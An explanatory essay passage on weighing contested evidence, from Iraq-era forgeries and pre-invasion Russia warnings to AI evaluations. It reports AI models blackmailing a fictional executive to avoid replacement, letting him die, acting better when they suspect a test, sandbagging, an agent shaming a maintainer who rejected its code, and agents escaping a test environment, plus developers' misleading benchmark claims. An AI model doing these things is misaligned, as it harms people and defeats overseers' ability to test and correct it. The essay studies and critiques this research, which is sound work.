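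The false alarm made later warnings harder to believe, though it is difficult to say by how much. On 29 August 2013, eight days after the sarin attack on Ghouta, the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against a government motion that opened the way to military action, even though British intelligence had called it highly likely that the Syrian government was responsible. Prime Minister David Cameron told the House that the Iraq episode had poisoned public opinion. US Secretary of State John Kerry assured reporters that the agencies had reviewed their evidence with Iraq in mind. President Barack Obama asked Congress to approve a strike, but Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons before any decisive vote.

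Many British members of parliament who opposed the motion accepted that a chemical attack had taken place. Some wanted to wait for the UN inspectors, and others doubted that bombing would help. The Iraq war had made them wary of both intelligence and wars in the Middle East, and the vote doesn't show how much each contributed to their opposition.

### "I remember WMDs in Iraq"

On 3 February 2022, State Department spokesman Ned Price said the United States had information that Russia was planning to stage a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion (State Department, 2022). He said one option was a propaganda video with false explosions and corpses. Axios' *AP reporter confronts Biden spokesperson over Russia allegations* (2022) recounts that when Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for evidence, Price replied that he had just delivered it and asked whether Lee wanted a printout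 of the briefing. Lee answered that he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, a remark that Common Dreams (2022) put in its headline.

Michigan Public's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine* (2022) reports Price's fuller defence that the department had to protect its sources and methods, and released information only when it was confident in it. That may well have been true, but officials had also been confident in 2002. Britain backed the accusation, and its support would have been more convincing if outsiders could have known that Britain had separate evidence.

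Lee was right to ask, because a government's statement that it has evidence is not additional evidence. The claim turned out to be part of a largely correct warning.

### Predictions that events could refute

The American and British governments could not show their sources, but they could publicly predict what Russia would do. In December 2021 American officials said Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. On 17 February 2022 Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council that Russia would manufacture a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings of its leaders, launch missiles and cyberattacks, and then send tanks towards targets including Kyiv. Four days later Russian television showed President Vladimir Putin questioning his security council about eastern Ukraine, and on 24 February the invasion began much as Blinken had described.

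A specific prediction works as evidence because a sender without inside knowledge will usually get it wrong. Suppose officials who know Russia's plans would get a list of specific predictions right 60 percent of the time, and officials who are guessing or lying would get it right 5 percent of the time. Someone who starts out 50 percent sure that the officials know the plans will be 92 percent sure if the list comes true and 30 percent sure if it doesn't. A vague forecast that tensions will rise might come true 95 percent of the time for the first group and 80 percent for the second, so the same person would be only 54 percent sure after it came true.

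This method has drawbacks. Press reports had named 16 February as a possible invasion date, and when that day passed without an invasion, a Russian spokeswoman mocked the warnings by asking for a schedule of the year's invasions so that she could plan her holiday. Many people believed the warnings only once the invasion began, when it was too late to prepare. French intelligence had seen the build-up but thought Russia's losses in conquering Ukraine would be too heavy. The Americans were right about the invasion, but many of their officials wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days.

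### Warnings that prevent what they predict

The staged video was a harder test. According to WHYY's *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine*, Price said the government had published the intelligence hoping to deter Russia. No video as elaborate as the one he described came out. Russia may have dropped the plan because of the publicity, or may never have chosen that option.

Suppose publicity stops a real plot 80 percent of the time. If no video appears, an undecided listener's belief in the warning should fall only slightly, from 50 to 44 percent. But the drops add up with each plot the government stops. After five such warnings and no videos, a listener who began undecided about whether the government has real sources or makes everything up should be only about 25 percent confident that the sources are real.

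On 17 February, Blinken said that if Russia did not invade, the United States would be relieved and would gladly accept the criticism. This showed he was willing to be embarrassed, but it did not give listeners a way to tell whether an attack had been prevented or had never been planned.

People who issue warnings can partly avoid the problem by also predicting things the warning is unlikely to change. Russia could cancel a video overnight, but it could not easily hide tens of thousands of troops that were visible in commercial satellite images. Some of the cruder staging also left evidence. When separatist leaders in eastern Ukraine announced an emergency evacuation on 18 February, metadata in the video files showed that they had recorded the announcements two days earlier.

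Warnings about AI have an advantage here, because an evaluator can often test a dangerous capability without causing the harm. The contractor with the power-grid transcript could predict that the named model will complete at least 20 of 50 new attack tasks on a simulated grid, and let an outside evaluator choose the tasks. The developer would have to preserve that version of the model, since fixing the problem before the test could make a true warning look false. Predictions about events in the outside world are less reliable evidence, because someone who predicts an AI-run cyberattack could carry it out.

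### The same checks against an AI forger

Most of the errors that exposed the Niger letters would now be easy to avoid. A forger could ask a chatbot to check each date, title and law.

| Check | Result in 2003 | Value against a forger using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, spelling, officials' titles, laws | Several errors | Low, because the forger can check public facts too |
| Comparison with genuine letters | Format and signatures did not match | High if the forger has never seen similar letters |
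| Asking the supposed parties | Both denied the deal | Low, because guilty parties would also deny it |
| Whether the deal was feasible | Doubtful, since a French-led consortium controlled the mines | Moderate, because the forger can invent a more feasible deal |
| Tracing who supplied each report | Neglected until too late | High, because better writing does not create a second source |

Errors can still expose a careless forger, but their absence now adds little reason to trust a document. Checkers also have reason to keep some of their comparison material private. The next forger can use the published list of mistakes in the Niger letters to avoid repeating them, but a language model has no access to the reference numbers in a government's unpublished registers of outgoing letters.

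The last check in the table is to ask where Martino got the letters, who had handled them, and whether Italy and France had relied on him too. This needs no technical skill. A transcript of a dangerous AI conversation can likewise appear in a newspaper, a think-tank report and a senator's speech within a week, even though all three got it from the same anonymous email.

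## Staged demonstrations of AI scheming and the lesson of ape language

Unlike the Niger letters, the best-known evidence that AI models might act against the people they work for has a known origin. In June 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published "Agentic Misalignment", an openly staged experiment in which AI models threatened to expose an invented executive's affair. Critics accept that the models wrote the threats but dispute whether the experiment provides any evidence of how AI systems behave outside it.

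### The blackmail study

*Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the researchers gave 16 models from several developers a job at an invented company, Summit Bridge, with a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness. Each model could read the company's email and send its own. It then found messages showing that the company was adopting a "global perspective" and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge, Kyle Johnson, was hiding an affair. Other messages said that the remaining decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds. This left the model little choice but to accept its replacement or threaten Johnson.

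A run counted as blackmail only if Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged it to be blackmail and a text search found the right email address and threatening words. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 percent of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. According to Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, each rate comes from 100 runs. The margin of error at 80 percent is therefore about 8 points, which is too large to rank the last three models.

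The researchers also varied the scenario. The table combines results from *Good Models, Bad Choices* and VentureBeat.

| Version of the scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Model faces replacement and its goal conflicts with the company's | Blackmail in 65 to 96 percent of runs among leading models |
| Model faces replacement, but its successor shares its goal | Models still blackmailed |
| Neither threat nor conflict | No harmful behaviour, with one exception |
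| Instructions forbid using personal affairs as leverage | Blackmail fell from 96 to 37 percent |

In another version, the researchers asked Claude to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If the conclusion caused the difference, tests understate the danger. But the researchers did not control which conclusion Claude reached, and it may have been more likely to conclude that the situation was real when it was already reasoning towards blackmail. Both figures are far below the 96 percent that Claude Opus 4 reached in the main version, so merely asking Claude to consider the question seems to have reduced blackmail.

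The researchers acknowledged that the scenarios were artificial. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, quotes their statement that they "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". In the most extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", most models cancelled an emergency alert and left the executive to die. The researchers had seen no such behaviour in real use. They released their code, so anyone with access to the models could rerun the scenarios.

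### Washoe, Nim and Clever Hans

A month later, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a critique of research on AI *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

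Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe in a trailer, with clothes and toys, and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird" and seemed to have invented a new phrase. Francine Patterson reported that Koko, a gorilla, had learned more than 1,000 signs. In 1978, Patterson declared that language was no longer exclusive to humans.

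Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that apes could learn language. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky, and hoped Nim might one day interpret for wild chimpanzees. Unlike his colleagues, Terrace recorded the sessions and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that asked for an orange over and over, without grammar. He seemed to have learned that signing a lot, in almost any order, brought food. After Terrace published his results in 1979, funding for the field collapsed.

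Nim's trainers had repeated the mistake made with Clever Hans, a German horse that drew crowds in the early 1900s by stamping out the answers to sums. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was watching his trainer, who unknowingly signalled when to stop.

### Four charges

Summerfield and colleagues first criticize scheming research for relying on anecdotes. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, into solving a test meant to keep bots out. Many people have repeated the story without mentioning that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. OpenAI did not publish the full exchange, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher prompted the lie.

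The second criticism is that some studies lacked controls. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and they did. That result is equally consistent with the models simply following instructions. Another study counted unexpected chess moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might just have been bad moves.

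These two charges weaken the blackmail study only slightly, because it reported rates over many runs and included a version without the threat. The third charge is more serious. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. Nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two. A model that wavers between finishing its task and obeying an order to shut down may be doing the same thing, but people cite it as evidence that AI could destroy humanity.

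Conflicting instructions could partly explain the blackmail results. One model used the affair in 37 percent of runs after researchers had forbidden it, possibly because the ban conflicted with its mission. The explanation works less well for models that blackmailed Johnson even when their successors would pursue the same mission. Role-play could explain both results, because a scenario with a tight deadline and a convenient secret resembles a thriller, and a model trained on thrillers can continue one.

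The fourth charge is that researchers use words such as "willing" and "pretending", which presume beliefs and intentions. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who plays a gangster convincingly but would not hurt anyone offstage. They worry about the claims such language lets researchers make. There is less support for the related worry that it misleads the public. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans neutral articles about AI in either human-like or mechanical wording and found that the wording made little or no difference to how their views changed. Another 97 people read explicit warnings about AI's dangers, and their views shifted substantially. The experiment measured only immediate effects and did not use reports of AI misbehaviour, where the wording might matter more.

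The comparison with apes also has limits. Nobody could raise Nim again without the prompting, but a critic of the blackmail study can download the code, change one email and rerun the experiment. Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI abilities, unlike those of apes, are growing fast, and that releasing rough results early is sometimes justified. They want better evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously, and they don't claim that it is impossible.

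### What the builders reply

Researchers who build these demonstrations accept much of the critique. One researcher who worked on the blackmail study agreed that claims about how often a model will misbehave need careful controls, because it is easy to make a model do almost anything by telling it to. But he described the study as *red-teaming*, a deliberate search for failures. If a developer hopes that its model will never blackmail anyone, a single case is enough to show that it can. He also rejected the suggestion that the researchers had "admitted" the artificial set-up in an appendix, and the statement that Nolan quotes supports him on this.

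On language, he argued that the actor comparison favours the builders. Developers train a model to play one character, the helpful assistant, and most users meet that character. If the assistant is best described as having goals, people need to know what it does in pursuit of them, whatever is true of the "actor" underneath. The Next Web (2026) argues in practical terms that a threat does the victim the same harm whether or not the AI was playing a role.

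*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial scenarios as a way to map which situations produce which behaviour. It proposes measuring how long skilled people need to get a model to blackmail someone, which would give some idea of how likely others are to elicit it by accident. *AIs will be used in unhinged configurations* adds that real deployments are often strange too, because users write odd prompts and the software around a model has bugs. That is a good reason not to dismiss a scenario for being weird, though it doesn't show that a given scenario will occur.

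### What a staged case can and cannot prove

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish *capability*, what a model can do, from *propensity*, what it tends to do. The blackmail study is strong evidence that models could find compromising information in emails, connect it to their own replacement and write a usable threat without being explicitly asked to. A model that couldn't do this would almost never have produced the result, so the likelihood ratio for the capability claim is very high.

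The ratio is much lower for the claim that a model would blackmail people in ordinary use. Suppose researchers who keep revising a scenario can get a high blackmail rate from 95 percent of models that would blackmail people in ordinary use, and from 80 percent of models that never would. The ratio is then 95/80, or about 1.2. Someone who thought the claim was 10 percent likely before seeing a high rate should think it about 12 percent likely afterward.

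*Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes Aengus Lynch, who co-authored the study, saying that the researchers iterated "hundreds of prompts" to trigger blackmail in Claude and were then shocked to find that the same prompts worked on every other leading model. The researchers were selecting scenarios rather than lucky runs, since chance could not turn a rare behaviour into 96 cases out of 100. The nine models from other developers also served as a fresh test, because the researchers had tuned the prompts on Claude. But because the scenarios were selected, the 96 percent figure does not measure how often models would blackmail a typical employer.

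Seeing no bad behaviour in a test would also prove less than it seems to. A model that blackmails in 3 percent of runs has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without blackmailing anyone. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would almost certainly not appear in 100 runs, but it would occur about a thousand times in a billion conversations.

More runs don't help if the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a harmful objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one, so a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1. Behavioural tests can therefore reveal a capability but can't rule out a hidden objective. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong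 evidence* reaches a similar conclusion, but still recommends such tests as part of a larger safety plan.

Evaluators could instead look for deception in a model's internal activity. Seth and Sankarapu cite a method that did this and caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones, a likelihood ratio of at least 95. But researchers measured those rates in staged scenarios too, so they may not hold in real use. Outside evaluators also rarely have the access the method requires.

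### Reruns and better designs

By 2026, many models no longer misbehaved much in the original scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought (2026)*, a study of a technique for ethical reasoning, reran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage after preregistering its prediction. Every model clearly refused the espionage. In the blackmail scenario, the models mostly refused or ran out of space while apparently about to refuse. The study recommends harder and less public scenarios. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) ran the released code on Alibaba's Qwen models and found low blackmail rates, which changed little when they told the models that the situation was real.

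Anthropic had meanwhile retrained its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) looks back on that work. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports the company's view that the behaviour came mainly from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Anthropic wrote stories in which AI characters in similar predicaments choose differently and explain why. According to The Next Web, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test. But the stories resemble the test, so the score may partly show that Claude has learned how this kind of story should end.

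It does not rule out failures elsewhere. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of misbehaviour by leading models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers.

*SchemeArena (2026)* also responds to the complaint about controls, by varying the features of a scenario separately to show which one matters. It measures propensity by observing what an agent does without guidance, and capability by observing what it does with guidance. It also checks whether reasoning about scheming leads to scheming, and whether agents scheme without first writing about it. This is closer to Terrace's approach than a single dramatic story is. The models it tested, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were already old when it appeared.

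Sutradhar and Roger tried to control what a model believes about its situation. They trained a small model on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing each fact in a tag before the document, so that the model would later treat any new fact in the tag as true. On simple questions, the model relied on a new fact as if it already knew it in 86 percent of answers, up from 9 percent. The effect was weaker when users challenged the model. If the method works on larger models, researchers could assign the belief "this is real" at random and test whether it causes the gap between 55.1 and 6.5 percent. Sutradhar and Roger's first attempts to use the method in safety tests did not help, because small models often already acted as if they believed the ordinary prompt.

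### Evidence from real use

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, argued that the best evidence would come from catching a scheming model that nobody had set up to scheme. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, looked for such cases in transcripts and screenshots posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. Software reduced about 3.4 million posts to 183,420 possible reports. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9, and after removing duplicates the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5.

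In the most serious case, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later released its standing instructions, and nothing in them called for anything like this, though that evidence depends on the owner's honesty. The agent pressured a person who stood in its way, although it did not blackmail him, and no researcher had arranged the situation.

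Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 over the period, while posts reporting possible scheming rose by a factor of only 1.7, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But nobody knows how many conversations the incidents came from, and people may have been using more agents for longer tasks. Almost three quarters of the incidents received the minimum score of 5, which allows for partial evidence or doubts about credibility.

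Evidence from real use can also be forged. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that people can doctor screenshots. They told the scoring model to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible reports, but a careful fake would pass. Users see models in natural settings but have much weaker proof of what a model did than a laboratory has from an artificial test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The case was unusual because it involved both real harm and detailed records.

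### "It was staged"

In 2026 Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* reported a televised dispute about the study. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to". But the researchers had given the models the email access they used to blackmail Johnson. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council of science advisers, replied that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline and that blackmail was the only logical result. He added that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

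Sacks was largely right about how the researchers built the scenario. He went too far in treating the models' behaviour as mere obedience, since some used blackmail after being told not to. His last point is fair about blackmail, but the matplotlib case shows that an agent can put pressure on someone without a researcher's help.

Everyone agreed on which models wrote the threats, and nobody claimed that Anthropic had altered them. Yet to a listener without time for the details, "it was staged" has much the same effect as "it was faked". Both suggest that someone produced the alarming evidence to make an impression, and that it would have appeared whether or not there was any danger. The listener can then ignore all of it, including the part that was sound. We can only guess how strong this effect is, because the experiments on politicians' scandals tested false claims of misinformation rather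 than claims of staging.

The charge of staging may be harder to answer, because it is true. A fact-checker can show that a recording is genuine, but digital signatures and published code don't address the objection that the company in the scenario was invented. The best answer is to explain the purpose of the staging. Engineers stage car crashes too, and people learn from them because the speeds and collisions resemble those on real roads. Someone who demonstrates a dangerous AI behaviour has to argue that the scenario resembles real conditions in the same way, and exaggerations like Atkins's make that harder.

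### What to publish

A demonstration will persuade more people if sceptics can see how much of the result came from the staging. For that, they need:

- **The prompts**, including every message the model saw, so that they can look for the kind of cues Nim's trainers gave.
- **The number of attempts**, meaning both the runs behind each rate and the earlier versions of the scenario. "Hundreds of prompts" is a useful disclosure, but a log would show how far the researchers had to push before the behaviour appeared.
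- **The controls**, such as a version without the threat, one with an acceptable way out, and one in which the same conflict is about something harmless, like desserts.
- **The failures**, including models that refused and changes that made the behaviour disappear.
- **The code**, with the scoring rules and full transcripts, so that others can rerun the test and check what counted as blackmail.

If researchers publish everything at once, developers can train later models on the scenario, and those models may then pass without being any safer. Researchers can keep a few comparable scenarios private and let an outside evaluator run them on each new model. A model that never blackmails anyone in the published scenario but does so in a private one has learned only to pass the published test.

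## Test results that outsiders could not reproduce

Sceptics could rerun the blackmail study because Anthropic had released its code. AI developers often give outsiders less, sometimes only a table of scores on launch day. Between September 2024 and May 2025, three prominent claims about what AI can do failed when checked. The first two failed within days and the third after about half a year, mainly because outsiders could test the first two themselves.

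### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he called the world's top open-source model. He said he had made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to check its own answers, and that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several standard tests. He put the model's weights online.

The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Shumer's Reflection model did worse than the Llama model he had started from. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and mixed several models together. He gave a few people private access to another version, which scored better, but Artificial Analysis could not confirm which model it was testing. The new weights that later appeared did worse than the private version. The Decoder's *World's "best open-source model" falls short of promised performance* (2024) adds that users found signs of the Reflection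 service sometimes passing questions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of this happened within five days.

In early October Sahil Chaudhary, whose company had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem with the weights, data and test code. He had found a bug in the original test code that inflated some scores, including both maths results. The table shows the percentages in VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024).

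| Test | Announced | Post-mortem |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 89.9 | 90.9 |
| Science (GPQA) | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 99.2 | 95.2 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 79.7 | 70.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 90.1 | 87.6 |

Shumer conceded that the model had not achieved the scores he announced, but nobody showed that he or Chaudhary had faked them. Chaudhary denied that the service had used Claude, and said he could reproduce some of the odd answers that had made people suspect it. A Reddit user objected that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model to give those answers. The developers could have met that objection by publishing a *commitment* at launch. A commitment is a fingerprint of a file that fixes the file's content without revealing it. It would not have proved which model the service was running.

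### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, its launch text, which Willison reproduces, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena. Visitors to this public leaderboard type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores. Ignoring ties, a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* with probability

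1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 percent of the votes.

The experimental version was not the one people could download. On 8 April, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized the model to please human voters, and published more than 2,000 of the contests (Willison, 2025). The model's answers in these contests were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons (The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 11 April (Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

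Meta replied that it experiments with many versions. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges, despite its title, that LMArena did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. The votes were genuine, but they were for a different model from the one Meta was giving away, and Meta had not said that the score did not apply to the released model.

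Developers could also test several versions of a model on the leaderboard and publish only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately in March. To show that this selection helps even without a better model, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

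LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a gap of this size was ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. Each copy's margin of error was about 21 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimated a smaller gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had collected 2,000 more votes.

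New votes remove luck but not the advantage of a version tuned to voters' tastes, because new voters have similar tastes. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address developers testing dozens of models and publishing only the best one's score.

In January 2026 Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that Llama 4's results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests (The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*). His account may be second-hand, because he had also said he'd had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama. At least one of Meta's other scores held up when the research group Epoch AI reran the GPQA science test on Llama 4 Maverick and got 67 percent, against Meta's reported 69.8 percent. A gap that large would arise by chance about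 one time in three.

### The materials laboratory

*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) claimed to study 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company. The company had supposedly given an AI tool for inventing materials to teams in three waves, in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents, and that the output of the best scientists nearly doubled while the bottom third gained little.

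Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student at MIT, and two of the university's best-known economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, championed his paper. Testimony to Congress cited it in November 2024, the month it appeared online, and *Nature* highlighted it a few weeks later.

The first recorded challenge came from a reader with no access to the data. In the Wall Street Journal investigation *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart report that the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and Autor on 5 January 2025. Elkan thought the tool was too good for its supposed date, 2022. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. The professors took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February.

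On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It kept the findings of its review confidential, citing student privacy laws. Corning and 3M later told the journalists Dugan and Lahart that they had not run the experiment or shared data with Toner-Rodgers. The journalists also found that the number of teams had fallen from 421 in an April 2024 draft to 221 in September.

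Dugan and Lahart conclude that he appears to have invented the whole study. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the agreement to use them. MIT has not publicly said which is true. Either way, the paper influenced debates about AI for six months, and readers could not rerun the experiment because they couldn't identify the company where it was said to have taken place.

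### Reruns and fresh questions

Outsiders can check a test score by rerunning the same questions or by writing new ones. Rerunning the questions can reveal a bug or a switched model, but not a model that has learned the answers. The Decoder quotes Nvidia researcher Jim Fan as saying that training a model on paraphrased test questions was easy enough to set as student homework. Questions that the developer has never seen remove the advantage of such training.

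Suppose a developer claims that its model answers 90 percent of questions correctly, and an outsider finds that it gets 70 of 100 fresh questions right. If the claim were true, the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, would be

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points

The result is 20 points below the claim, or about 6.7 standard errors. A model that really scored 90 percent would do this badly about once in 40 million attempts.

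The outsider can rule out bad luck, but can't yet accuse anyone of cheating. The next step is to run the developer's original questions in the same way. If the model again scores about 70 percent, the outsider is probably using a different model or different settings from the developer's. If it scores 90 percent, the difference comes from the questions. The model may have seen the original ones in training, or the fresh ones may be harder. Trying both sets on another model, trained before the original questions were published, can help show which. If that model does equally well on both, the fresh questions probably aren't harder, and the first model probably benefited from having seen the original ones.

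Small exaggerations are harder to catch. If the true figure is 85 percent, the outsider needs about 300 questions to detect the difference four times out of five. Epoch AI compared GPQA scores for models from eight developers with its own reruns and found no significant difference for any of them. Its standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could have missed exaggerations of 3 or 4 points. It also reran the same questions, so it could not rule out memorized answers. Still, the result is good evidence against large-scale invention of scores.

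*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review that found only 16 percent of 445 articles on AI tests used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend drawing questions from recent sources and recording exactly which version of a model and test produced each score.

### Plans and logs

A developer can also limit its own choices by registering a plan with someone else before testing, stating which version it will test, how many times, and what score would count as dangerous. Without a plan, readers can't tell whether the developer set the standard before or after seeing the result. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, it said that the model did so well on a set of biology questions that the test could no longer rule out danger. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic said only that its models were below the threshold.

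A full log includes the runs that a summary leaves out. LMArena's records of 2,000 contests helped because readers could see the style that had won votes, and because LMArena rather than Meta had kept them. A developer that keeps the only log can delete entries before publication, unless it commits to each one when recording it.

Developers still revise results without showing how they got the new figures. In September 2026 OpenAI published the launch post for its model Astra, took it down and republished it with different figures that seemed to favour the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that the company would not say why it had withdrawn the post but said the reason was unrelated to the figures. The changes may have been corrections, and a dated log of every run would have let readers check.

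### The STREAM standard

Developers may also withhold details of tests for dangerous abilities because those details could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and a report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

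| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which danger the test concerns, and what scores would rule it in or out |
| Test design and grading | Number and type of questions, and how graders judged the answers |
| Drawing out the ability | Exact model version, active safeguards and prompting methods |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty and number of runs |
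| Comparison | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | Conclusions, what would refute them, and any notable disagreements |

For full credit, the developer must also say whether it set its thresholds before running the test. It can leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and that party attests to them.

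McCaslin and colleagues say they grade only the reporting. A badly designed test can earn full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws, and the grade doesn't measure whether the model is safe. STREAM makes a report easier to check, but readers must trust that it is true unless someone with access checks it. Naming the exact version would have prevented the confusion over Llama 4, but Shumer could have filled in the form honestly without noticing the bug. Toner-Rodgers described his scientists and methods at length, and readers still had no way to check them.

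### Scores that don't support the conclusion

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argues that developers' reassurances often don't follow from their own results. OpenAI reported that its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. But it concluded, without explaining why, that o3 was only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make biological weapons. Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing the model's scores with human scores. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its thresholds of concern but mostly did not explain what those thresholds meant.

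Stein-Perlman also accuses developers of not trying hard enough to get good results from their models, which makes a dangerous model look safe. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 percent. Scores also depend on how many attempts the model is allowed. A model that solves a task one time in five has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and a real attacker can keep trying. DeepMind once raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

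Some readers defended the developers. One argued that high thresholds are reasonable because tests, unlike real work, don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be of little practical help. That is a fair argument, but it also counts against treating low scores as reassurance. The same reader agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning. Another asked who gets to decide what counts as a good test. Whatever the answer, Stein-Perlman's main request is that developers publish their results, say how they interpret them and say what would change their minds.

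His examples date from 2025, when developers also responded to some inconclusive tests by adding the safeguards that Bengio and colleagues list. Epoch AI's reruns don't answer his criticism, because a developer can report a score accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Fines for false reassurance

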